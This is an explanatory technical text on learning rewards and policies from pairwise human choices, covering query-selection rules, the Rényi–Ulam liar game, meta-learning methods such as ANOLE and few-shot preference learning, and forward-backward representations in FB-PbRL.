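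The machine has to find a policy whose run would score well. It draws one weight vector from the belief and computes the best policy for it. It then averages all the weight vectors under which that policy would beat the best run so far, and computes the best policy for the average. It repeats this averaging step until the score stops rising, which took fewer than ten rounds. To avoid settling on a poor result, it restarts the search from ten different draws.

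In the simulated tests, a program again served as the chooser and compared whole trajectories. The grid task took about 30 comparisons, and the bicycle took 15. The pole on the cart took two on average, however error-prone the chooser was. Akrour and colleagues note that Wilson and colleagues needed about 15 queries for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. They attribute the difference to their use of a belief over utilities, which for the bicycle had a fifth as many parameters.

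Whole runs compare less favourably if one counts the steps the chooser has to watch. A successful bicycle run lasted 30,000 steps, so 15 new runs could add up to 450,000 steps, against 12,000 for 20 pairs of 300-step segments. But a whole run shows directly whether the bicycle stays up, and Wilson and colleagues needed someone to specify useful start states for their segments.

The 2014 paper also reports a test with a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. The robot needed ten comparisons when there were 13 possible states and 24 when there were 20. The paper doesn't specify whether a person or a program compared the robot's ten-step runs.

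### Why the most uncertain pair can be useless

The pair whose outcome is hardest to predict can be a poor one to show, because the person may be unable to tell the two options apart. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem. Suppose a car must learn how fast to merge, and any speed between 20 and 30 mph is equally likely to be right. If the passenger never made errors, asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph would be an excellent question, because the answer would cut the range in half. But no passenger can feel the difference. In the extreme case, the two trajectories are identical, so the person's choice is completely unpredictable and gives no information about their preferences.

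Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, selected the query expected to rule out the largest share of the belief. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always attains the best possible score under this rule.

Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the chooser's own uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer given w)]

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The first H term measures the machine's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures the uncertainty that would remain even with exact knowledge of what the person wanted.

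For the passenger's first query, the predicted probability of choosing the faster ride was 0.533, which has an entropy of 0.997 bits. A passenger who wants speed chooses the faster ride with probability 0.9 (0.469 bits), one who wants balance with probability 0.5 (1 bit), and one who wants smoothness with probability 0.2 (0.722 bits). These three entropies average 0.730 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.997 − 0.730 = 0.27 bits. For two identical rides, all three probabilities are 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

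The two measures can also disagree about real choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B would beat A 50.1% of the time and C would beat A only 31% of the time, so the outcome of A against B is harder to predict. But A against C yields more information, 0.40 bits compared with 0.23, because a passenger who wants speed or smoothness would easily choose between A and C. Information gain therefore favours C, which is better for finding out what the passenger wants, while expected utility of selection favoured B, which is slightly more likely to be a ride worth keeping.

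Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal by asking people to choose between whole trajectories. Fifteen people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. For the car and the tossing robot, they also reported seeing no difference between the options less often with information gain, and preferred the final behaviour learned from its questions.

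The formula also provides a stopping rule. If the burden of each question, such as the person's time, is measured in the same units as the gain, the machine should stop when the burden of every remaining question outweighs its gain. The belief can also start out informed by a demonstration rather than flat. In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with an arm, one demonstration followed by ten questions brought the estimate as close to the true weights as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration.

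### Designing the situation as well as the pair

Information gain can only rank the pairs that the machine considers. Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 randomly generated pairs, but random driving seldom looks like what anyone would want. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a varied set of weight vectors from the belief and computes the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the pair of these trajectories with the highest information gain. The person in effect compares what the robot would do under two different hypotheses.

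*CRED* also changes the map on which routes are compared. If every route to a customer's house is paved, no pair of routes can show how much the customer minds a delivery robot crossing the grass. *CRED* therefore searches imagined versions of the map, with different street surfaces, for the one whose best pair is most informative. This is possible because the belief is about utilities, and weights on grass and distance mean the same thing on a new map, whereas the parameters of a policy might not.

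In the user study, 25 people compared whole trajectories, drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. One task was to carry coffee across a cluttered table, and the other was to deliver food through a street network. Each person answered six queries per task for each of three methods. Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones:

| Method | Table, median correlation | Streets, median correlation | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
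|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

All the differences in correlation were statistically significant except the one between *CRED* and random trajectories on the table task. Participants also reported the lowest mental workload with *CRED*. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to express, so that there would be a correct answer to compare with: keep the coffee away from electronics and the robot off asphalt. The study shows that six well-chosen questions can recover a preference that a person holds clearly in mind, but people who are still working out what they want may answer less consistently.

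### Maximum regret

A machine may care less about how much it learns than about how wrong it could still be. The regret of staying with ride A is the utility that the passenger would lose by not getting something better. The machine can look for the alternative that would make this loss as large as possible, over all the weights that it still considers plausible:

maximum regret = max over w and new of [w·μ_new − w·μ_best]

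Ride B could be better than A by at most 1, if the passenger wants speed. Ride C could be better than A by 4, if the passenger wants smoothness. The rule therefore shows C, even though the probability that the passenger wants smoothness is only 0.13. A ride identical to A has a regret of 0, so this rule avoids useless pairs too.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied the idea to robot paths. They argue that a learner should judge its errors by the quality of the resulting path, because very different weights can produce the same path and small differences can matter a great deal. In simulations, their rule converged faster than one based on entropy and produced questions that were easier to answer. They left testing with real users to future work.

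### Language models

The same tools apply when the options are texts or images, although the chooser then compares whole responses. A reward model for a language model has far too many parameters for a sampled belief. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, keep a belief only about its last layer, which has roughly 512 parameters. They train the model as usual and then treat the last layer's weights as normally distributed around the fitted values. The spread in each direction depends on how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move that way. (Preferential Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a belief about the utility of every possible option, becomes too slow on problems of this size.)

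To form a pair, the program draws a set of weights from the belief and takes the response that scores highest under them. It picks the second response by a mixture of how strong that response is and how much its predicted chance of winning varies across the belief. That variance is zero when the two responses are identical, so it works much like information gain.

Another reward model made the choices in place of people. With 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture led to a reward model that predicted 59.7% of unseen choices correctly, against 56.1% with randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three runs. Guessing would get 50%. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but each came from a single run. Randomly chosen pairs gave a worse result with more than twice the data, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the gap. Cercola and colleagues did not test whether the language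 model itself improved.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and learns which of its answers suits a particular user. The method, UserAlign, keeps a set of plausible weight vectors instead of a probability for every one. It generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for a request, then shows the user the response that looks best so far next to the one with the maximum regret. It stops and returns the current best when the largest possible regret falls below a threshold.

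One version of the method allows for mistaken answers. Pădurean and colleagues prove that with high probability it returns a response close to the best in the pool, but it needed too many questions in practice. The version they recommend treats every answer as correct and discards all the weights that contradict it. Akrour and colleagues had allowed for wrong answers in their work with robots, and other researchers design their queries around a fixed budget of wrong answers. Pădurean and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one request. If the answers do conflict, the program uses the weights that fit them best.

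They tested this with 960 people recruited online. After the comparisons, each person judged the selected response against the model's default answer. Some participants played a described character, and others followed their own taste:

| Share preferring the selected response to the default | Food advice, 10 queries, own taste | Food advice, 10 queries, character | Images, 20 queries, own taste | Images, 20 queries, character |
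|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response, no queries | 43.8% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 46.9% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| UserAlign | 85.8% | 89.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from asking any questions, even random ones. Ten random questions about food raised the share by 33 points for people following their own taste, and choosing the questions well added another nine. The standard errors for the two query methods are between three and four points, so the nine-point advantage is less than twice the standard error of the difference, and the three-point advantage for images could easily be due to chance. The advantage was clearer when people played a character, whose tastes came from a short written description and may have been simpler than their own.

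## Using earlier tasks to learn a new one from few choices

Careful query selection gets more information from each answer, but the machine usually still starts every task from scratch. A self-driving car that has served hundreds of passengers has already encountered most of the ways passengers differ. If this experience narrows 1,024 possible tastes to 16, the car can identify a new passenger's taste from four answers instead of ten, provided the passenger makes no mistakes.

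Meta-learning uses a set of earlier tasks to prepare for learning the next one quickly. Researchers have applied it to pairwise choices in two ways. The first prepares a policy that a short vector can steer, then uses the person's choices to find the vector. The second prepares a reward model that a few choices can adjust, then trains a policy on the adjusted reward.

### A policy that takes a task vector

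Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, developed ANOLE, a method of the first kind. During training, the machine knows the reward for each earlier task. Each task has its own task vector of five numbers, which a single policy network receives along with the current state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy and the vectors together, so each vector comes to represent what distinguishes its task from the others. In the car, for example, one number might come to represent how fast the passenger wants to go. After training, giving the policy a different vector immediately changes its behaviour without altering its weights.

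A second network, the preference predictor, predicts which of two trajectories will be chosen. Given a vector z, it scores every state and action, adds up the scores along each trajectory, and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Ren and colleagues trained it on the earlier tasks, where the known rewards determine which trajectory is better.

On a new task, the method works as follows:

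1. The program draws a pool of candidate vectors. Training gives each earlier task a small cloud of vectors instead of a single point, and the candidates come from these clouds.
2. The chooser compares a pair of trajectories.
3. For each candidate vector, the program checks whether the predictor would have favoured the trajectory that the chooser picked. If not, that candidate's count of contradictions goes up by one.
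4. After the last answer, the program runs the policy with the candidate that has the fewest contradictions.

If the chooser errs at the same rate on every pair and all candidates start out equally likely, this candidate is also the most probable under Bayes' rule. But the count doesn't reflect how close each call was. A wrong prediction counts the same whether the candidate gave the chosen trajectory a 49% chance or a 1% chance.

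### Twenty questions with wrong answers

Finding the right vector is like playing twenty questions with someone who sometimes answers wrongly. Mathematicians call this the Rényi–Ulam game. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces it to Alfréd Rényi, who described it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam, who apparently came up with it independently. Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the other player may lie once or twice. The answer is 25 questions if one lie is allowed and 29 if two are.

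A counting argument gives the minimum. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and the questioner gets K answers, which can come out in 2^K different sequences. If no answer is wrong, each candidate produces one sequence, so K must be at least 10. If one answer may be wrong, each candidate can produce K + 1 sequences: one without an error, and one for each position where the error could fall. No two candidates may share a sequence, because the questioner could not tell which of them had produced it. Therefore

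1,024 × (K + 1) ≤ 2^K

With two possible errors, there are also K(K − 1)/2 ways to place both of them. Mancini and Maccone, in *Using Quantum Mechanics to Cope with Liars*, give the resulting condition in a form equivalent to

1,024 × (K² + K + 2) / 2 ≤ 2^K

| Wrong answers allowed | Fewest answers (K) | Sequences per candidate | Sequences needed | Sequences available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
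| 1 | 14 | 15 | 15,360 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 18 | 172 | 176,128 | 262,144 |

With 13 answers and one possible error, the candidates would need 14,336 sequences, but only 8,192 exist. With 17 answers and two possible errors, they would need 157,696, but only 131,072 exist.

This shows that fewer answers cannot be enough, but not that these numbers are sufficient. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a strategy that needs 14 answers when one may be wrong. The questioner numbers the candidates in binary and asks about each of the ten digits. One candidate then agrees with all ten answers, and ten others disagree with exactly one. Four more questions are enough to separate these eleven. Asking about every digit twice and settling any disagreement with a third question could take 21 questions. Pelc reports that 18 answers are enough when two may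 be wrong. As the number of allowed errors grows, each further error adds about three questions.

### Choosing pairs by volume

Elwyn Berlekamp extended this count to the middle of the game in 1968, while studying how to send messages over a noisy channel. Suppose that k of the K answers are in, that at most E of the K can be wrong, and that the answers so far contradict candidate z c(z) times. Berlekamp's volume is

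V = Σ over z of [C(K − k, 0) + C(K − k, 1) + … + C(K − k, E − c(z))]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of n. Each bracket counts the ways in which the chooser could still err if z were the right candidate. A candidate with more than E contradictions adds nothing.

Whichever pair the machine shows, the volumes that would follow the two possible answers always add up to the current volume. The machine therefore cannot make both of them small, and the best it can do is split the volume evenly. ANOLE's query rule picks the pair for which the worse outcome is as small as possible:

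next pair = the pair that minimises max(V if the first is chosen, V if the second is chosen)

Suppose three answers remain and the chooser may err once in the whole session. No answer so far has contradicted candidate A, and B, C, D and E have each been contradicted once. A contributes 1 + 3 = 4 to the volume and each of the others contributes 1, for a total of 8. The rule picks a pair that groups A with B against C, D and E, because either answer then leaves a volume of 4, which two more answers can resolve. A pair that separates A from all the others would leave a volume of 3 if the answer favoured A, but all five candidates would remain possible if it went the other way, and two more answers cannot separate five.

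A simple binary search would discard each candidate as soon as one choice contradicted it. Here only A would remain, so the search would have no basis for choosing one pair over another.

In the Rényi–Ulam game, the questioner can ask about any group of candidates, but a machine that shows trajectories can split the candidates only in ways its recorded trajectories allow. For each query, Ren and colleagues sampled 100 pairs from the recorded experience and used the best one. The figures of 14 and 18 are therefore minimums for a real session.

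### What ten answers achieved

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six families of tasks with simulated walking robots. Tasks within a family differed in the robot's target direction, speed or location. A program chose between fixed-length segments by their true return and gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. Each session had ten queries, and the volume allowed for two errors.

With these settings, each candidate vector can produce 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers, so the pool contained only 18 vectors (1,024 / 56 ≈ 18.3). Ten answers without errors could have distinguished 1,024 vectors. A small pool limits how closely the policy can match what the chooser wants. For instance, if the 18 vectors stand for random compass directions, the nearest one is about 9 degrees from the direction the chooser wants, on average.

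ANOLE clearly outperformed both simple binary search and randomly chosen pairs. All three counted contradictions the same way, so the difference came from the choice of queries. Even with random pairs, counting contradictions did better than a neural network trained to turn answers directly into a task vector.

When the program made no errors, simple binary search did as well as ANOLE, so the volume rule helps by tolerating wrong answers. That tolerance is limited, because at a 20% error rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in about a third of sessions. In another test, where errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, the program made hardly any because most pairs were easy to judge, and random pairs did about as well as the pairs ANOLE chose.

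Ren and colleagues also ran 60 sessions with human answers, 20 on each of three tasks. The participant saw the robot's paths on a flat plot, along with an assigned goal direction, and picked the path that better matched that direction. Only 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and the robots did better than with the error-prone program. At that error rate, more than two of ten answers should be wrong in only about 2% of sessions. As in the *CRED* study, though, the participant was not expressing their own preference.

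The policy can be trained even when the rewards of the earlier tasks are unknown. Ren and colleagues tried a version that learned those rewards from comparisons, and it still outperformed the networks that turned answers directly into vectors. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gets task vectors from experience without any earlier rewards.

### A reward model that adapts quickly

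Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, took the second approach. They pre-trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, using a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Let ψ be the weights of the reward model and L(ψ, Dᵢ) its Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons from task i, which is low when the model predicts them well. One step of adaptation to task i gives

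ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

where α is the step size and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Pre-training looks for the starting weights ψ that minimise the total loss after this step:

minimise Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ)

Ordinary training would minimise the loss before the step, which can lead to a different starting point. Suppose the model has a single weight, ψ, and two earlier tasks have losses of ψ²/2 and (ψ − 1)², so their ideal weights are 0 and 1. Ordinary training on both settles at ψ = 2/3. With a step size of 0.5, one step from there reaches 1 for the second task but only gets to 1/3 for the first. Meta-learning starts at ψ = 0 instead, because the first task then needs no change and one step takes the second to 1.

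On a new task, the chooser answers a batch of queries about segments from the current policy's runs. The program chooses the queries by training three reward models and looking for pairs of segments on which their predictions disagree most. After each batch, it resets the models to their pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. Reinforcement learning continues with the new reward until the next batch is due. A version that kept updating the same weights from batch to batch, instead of resetting them, did worse.

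### Twenty times fewer answers

The main test used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a window or opening a drawer. A program with access to the true reward compared segments of 25 steps. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method, few-shot preference learning, with PEBBLE, an earlier method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that uses no data from other tasks. They allowed a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE's developers had used, or 200 to 2,500 depending on the task. Few-shot preference learning reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the six test tasks. PEBBLE did not learn a useful policy from the same number of answers.

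The pre-training data came from ten other tasks, each with 25 variations and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled all 1.5 million comparisons using known rewards. Pre-training reduced the number of answers needed on the most demanding test task by 47,500. If people had to label the earlier comparisons too, the machine would need to learn more than 30 such tasks before pre-training reduced the total amount of labelling. The method therefore makes most sense when rewards or trained policies already exist for the earlier tasks.

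Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with human answers. One expert user, who knew the method and the tasks, taught four tasks with 36 to 100 answers each. The user could skip pairs that were too hard to judge, but skipped pairs counted towards the budget. Pairs chosen because the reward models disagreed about them often looked identical to a person, so the researchers chose more pairs at random than they had when the program gave the answers.

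On the window task, few-shot preference learning made progress with the expert's 64 answers, while PEBBLE failed completely. The expert and three other users also trained policies for a simpler task, moving a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, with 48 answers per policy. All four got better results with few-shot preference learning than with PEBBLE. Performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the task's true reward. These users all had experience of robot learning, and each trained only one policy per method on this task.

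For a test on real hardware, the researchers trained policies in simulation, again with a program as the chooser, and transferred them to a Franka Panda, a robot arm. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of a run:

| Task on the real arm | Few-shot preference learning | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
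| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Few-shot preference learning ended closer to the goal every time. However, none of the average distances met Hejna and Sadigh's threshold for success, which was within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

### What is left to do after the answers

For a new task, ANOLE only has to find a vector of five numbers. Once it has the answers, it counts how many each candidate vector contradicts and picks the vector with the fewest. The policy can use that vector immediately because all the reinforcement learning happened beforehand.

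With few-shot preference learning, the person's answers change the weights of a reward model, and the machine still has to learn a policy for the new reward. It does this between batches of questions, so the person answers a few and then waits. On the window task, the expert answered eight questions at a time, and the robot took 10,000 steps between batches. The expert spent about 45 minutes in total, although that included training four policies in parallel.

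The extra computation also lets the chooser see and respond to new behaviour as the policy improves. This matters for tasks with several stages, since nobody can judge where a robot puts a block until it has learned to pick one up. By contrast, ANOLE draws its pairs from recorded experience, and the chooser's answers can only select among behaviours the policy has already learned.

Both approaches have spread to language models. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (2026), a program chooses which language model handles each request, using a task vector that describes how the user weighs cost against quality. The program infers the vector from a short round of feedback at the start, because asking throughout would annoy users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead adapts a reward model, treating each user as a separate task with only a few comparisons.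 *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a task, so that a reward model can adapt to a new language from a few choices.

### When the new task is unfamiliar

Suppose the earlier passengers differed only in how they weighed speed against smoothness, and the next one wants to avoid motorways. ANOLE draws all its candidates from close to the earlier tasks, so none of them represents this preference. Ren and colleagues imposed the restriction because the policy may behave unpredictably when given a vector unlike those it trained on. The method will return whichever candidate best fits the passenger's answers. If that candidate still contradicts many of the answers, this would suggest that none of the candidates is right, but it could also mean that the passenger made several mistakes.

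ANOLE also assumes that only the reward changes. If the car itself handles differently, the vector cannot express that.

A reward model can in principle learn to penalise motorways, because the answers can change any of its weights. But with few answers, it stays close to what it learned before. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better on a task very different from the earlier ones. They saw a mild version of the problem when the expert user taught the robot to close a door. The pre-trained model favoured grasping the handle first, although the robot could just slam its arm into the door. PEBBLE did not have this bias and made real progress on the task.

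The breadth of the earlier data matters too. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested few-shot preference learning with only 100 human comparisons from each of two or three earlier tasks, instead of 1.5 million artificial ones. The method performed poorly on every new task, even with 100 human comparisons from that task.

### Transferring preferences without new answers

Wang and colleagues designed PrefO2O for this situation, and it requires no human comparisons for the new task. It starts from the same 100 human comparisons of segments per earlier task. One network turns each segment into a vector, and the program subtracts one segment's vector from the other's. A second network compresses this difference. Training pushes the compressed differences from separate tasks towards similar distributions, while keeping enough information to predict which segment the person preferred.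 A reward model learns from the same comparisons.

As the policy acts on the new task, the program forms pairs of segments from its runs. It matches these with the labelled pairs from earlier tasks using optimal transport, a method that matches two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch. Here the mismatch is small when matched points have similar distances to the other points in their own set. The program then labels each new pair by a weighted vote of the old pairs matched to it. If 60% of the matching weight comes from old pairs in which the first segment won, 30% from pairs in which the second won, and 10% from ties, the program records a preference for the first segment.

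The program weights each artificial label by multiplying the winning share, 0.6 in this case, by a number that falls as the new pair becomes less similar to the earlier data. It then uses the weighted labels to update the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves the policy as usual.

In simulation, PrefO2O matched or outperformed methods that learned from error-free comparisons on the new task. When the earlier comparisons came from a different type of robot, its performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real Kinova arm, policies trained in simulation succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at moving an object into a container. An earlier transfer method, which matches raw trajectories, succeeded in 2 of 10 and 1 of 10, respectively.

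The method works because people's choices on different tasks have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues found that in the segments people preferred in their data, the robot made more progress towards the relevant object, took a more direct path and, to a lesser extent, moved more smoothly than in the segments people rejected. They acknowledge that PrefO2O may fail if the new task depends on a quality that didn't matter in any of the earlier tasks.

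Without new answers, the machine also cannot detect that it has inferred the wrong preference. Its confidence depends on whether the matched old labels agree and how closely the new pair resembles earlier ones. The labels can agree and the resemblance can be close even when the person wants something different this time. For the same reason, two people who want different things from the same robot will get the same policy.

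The tests could not reveal this problem, because every task had a fixed goal against which the researchers measured success. Most tasks also had their own objects, which may have made the goal easier to infer. But suppose a window is half open, and one person wants it closed while another wants it fully open. The machine has the same earlier data and the same surroundings in both cases, so it can't tell which goal the person has without asking. One reliable answer would be enough to identify the goal, or three answers if one might be wrong.

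## Changing the representation in response to choices

ANOLE learns task vectors from earlier tasks, and it may switch to a different vector when a passenger answers a question. The answer doesn't change what each vector means, because the representation is fixed after training. A machine can also change the representation itself in response to answers, so that two rides it used to represent almost identically become easy to tell apart.

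Moving the point takes few answers because the point consists of few numbers, but it fails if no point matches what the passenger wants. Changing the representation can fix that, but it uses a few hundred answers to adjust many thousands of network weights, and many of the changes that fit those answers will be wrong for other rides.

### Forward-backward representations

A recent method called FB-PbRL does both. It builds on forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021 to prepare policies for new tasks before anyone has specified a reward.

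The starting point is the successor measure, which gives the expected number of visits a policy makes to every state after a given first state and action. A visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy drives on a side street for one step and on the motorway ever after. The side street gets 1 visit and the motorway gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. This policy is worth 1 + 18 = 19 to a passenger who values each step at 1 on the side street and 2 on the motorway, and 1 − 9 = −8 to one who values a motorway step at −1 instead of 2. The visits are the same for both passengers, so the machine can compute them before encountering either one.

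A complete table of visits would need an entry for every combination of starting point, destination and policy. Two networks, F and B, compress the table by turning each starting point and each destination into a short vector:

visits to s′ from (s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F is the forward representation and B the backward one. The task vector z identifies the policy, and ρ(s′) is the share of the stored data that state s′ makes up. The value of an action is the sum of visits times rewards. Since F does not depend on the destination, it comes out of the sum:

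value of (s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z = average of B(s′) r(s′) over the stored data

The policy for z takes the action with the highest value. Once F and B are trained, getting a policy for a new reward r only requires computing this average, with no further reinforcement learning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the same construction for a humanoid robot, where z determines whether the robot tracks a movement or maximises a reward.

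Pretraining requires no rewards. The program draws many vectors z, trains the policy for each, and adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted at one step agree with those predicted at the next. In FB-PbRL, half of these vectors are random directions and the other half are B(s) for some stored state s, where B(s) corresponds to a reward given only at s.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact factorisation needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. With any shorter vectors, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. It is also unknown whether training converges in general, because F and the policies depend on each other. In a toy problem with three states, training had not converged to the right answer after 100,000 steps. A simpler variant predicts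 only the visits of the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged within 40,000 steps and scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks.

### From a choice to a task vector

The formula for z needs a reward for every stored state, which pairwise choices do not provide. FB-PbRL, presented in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, therefore searches for the z that best explains the choices.

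It assumes that the reward is linear in B, so that r(s) = B(s) · w for some weights w. Substituting this into the formula gives z = Hw, where H is the second-moment matrix of B, the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ. Pretraining pushes H towards the identity matrix, which leaves z = w. The same vector then scores behaviour and selects the policy that should score best.

A segment σ has its own vector, B(σ), which is the average of B over its states. It does the same job as the clustered histogram in the 2011 method, except that a network has learned the entries. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

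P(σ⁺ over σ⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z·B(σ⁺) − z·B(σ⁻)))

where σ⁺ is the segment the chooser picked and σ⁻ the one they rejected. (The formula uses averages over the segment instead of sums, so longer segments do not make the chooser more reliable.) The search minimises −log P over all the recorded choices. The researchers point out that this has the form of a contrastive loss, which image-recognition systems use to pull matching pictures together and push others apart. Here it pulls z towards preferred segments and away from rejected ones.

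Suppose the vectors have two entries, z is (0.6, 0.8), the preferred segment is at (0.8, 0.2) and the rejected one at (0.2, 0.8). Their scores are 0.64 and 0.76, so the model gave the observed choice a probability of only 0.47. One gradient step with step size 1 adds (1 − P)(B(σ⁺) − B(σ⁻)) to z:

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.53 × (0.6, −0.6) = (0.92, 0.48)

Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.46), and the probability of the observed choice rises to 0.56.

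This is logistic regression with 50 or 100 unknowns. As long as F and B stay frozen, the loss is convex in z, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. This guarantee applies only before the rescaling, because the set of vectors of a fixed length is not convex.

### Moving the vector and the representation together

The best z for the choices can lie far from any segment in the data, in a region where pretraining gave the policy little practice. FB-PbRL therefore goes on to change F and B. Each round of this fine-tuning does the following:

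1. It updates F and B on stored experience, so that they keep predicting visits correctly under the current z.
2. It updates both B and z on a batch of choices.
3. It improves the policy for the current z.

In the example, changing B means moving the segments instead of z. A step of size 0.1 moves the preferred segment to (0.83, 0.24) and the rejected one to (0.17, 0.76). With z still at (0.6, 0.8), the probability of the observed choice rises from 0.47 to 0.50. But B is a network, so the same update also moves every other state that resembles those in the two segments.

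The loss is no longer convex when z and B are trained together. Reversing the signs of both leaves every prediction unchanged, so each good solution has an equally good mirror image. Halfway between the two, z and B are zero and every prediction is 50%, so the loss is higher than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex loss. Training may therefore reach different solutions from different starting points. The researchers tried starting from four vectors at once and adding noise to z, but neither led to better policies.

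### Results with 2,000 choices

The main tests covered 16 simulated tasks, four for each of a two-legged cheetah, a walker, a four-legged robot and a point moving through a maze of four rooms. For each of these, the stored data consisted of 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps, recorded by a program that looked for unfamiliar states. Another program stood in for the chooser. It compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments by their true return and, except in the maze, declared a tie when the difference was small. The table gives the average score over the four tasks, with a maximum of about 1,000:

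| Tasks | Best of five earlier methods | FB-PbRL, changing only z | FB-PbRL, changing z, F and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Moving z alone beat the earlier methods everywhere except in the maze, and changing the representation added about 180 to 500 points. But changing the representation could not make up for missing experience. Runs started in the top-left room and rarely reached the bottom-right one. When that room was the goal, the full method scored 6, while two of the earlier methods scored 53 and 78.

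A second test compared FB-PbRL with methods that received the true reward for 10,000 stored steps. FB-PbRL received 2,000 choices between segments from the same number of steps. It scored 826 on the four-legged robot, against 562 for the ordinary forward-backward method. On the walker it came slightly behind, with 699 against 720. FB-PbRL retrained its representation for each task while the methods with rewards kept theirs fixed, so the test does not show that choices are more useful than rewards.

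FB-PbRL's performance declined slowly as the choices became fewer or less accurate. On the four-legged robot, going from 2,000 choices to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. With 20% of the choices corrupted, FB-PbRL still outperformed the earlier methods.

A more obvious method is to fit a separate reward model to the choices and compute z from its predictions. On two walker tasks, the predicted rewards bunched together in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies did much worse than those from true rewards. When a reward model was also used for fine-tuning, average scores were 85 to 194 points lower than with the contrastive loss. One likely reason is that a network with three hidden layers can fit 2,000 choices in many more ways than a vector of 100 numbers can. Replacing the contrastive loss with one that only requires a fixed margin also lowered scores, by 35 to 93 points.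 On the walker, segment length made little difference.

Three tests each used 100 or 200 choices that people had made between segments. FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89 on two versions of a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, compared with 76 and 75 for an earlier method. On a button-pressing task it succeeded 71% of the time, about the same as the best earlier method. But 60% and 55% of the human choices in the pen data contradicted the task's reward, more than the 50% expected from random choices. The good pen scores are therefore very unlikely to have come from following the human choices. For the pen, the researchers had also trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions, which may explain much of the result.

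### Offline choices and online search

FB-PbRL is an offline method. It starts from a fixed set of choices between stored segments, and the chooser never sees what the new policy does. It uses these choices to update a representation but does not propose new pairs for the chooser to compare.

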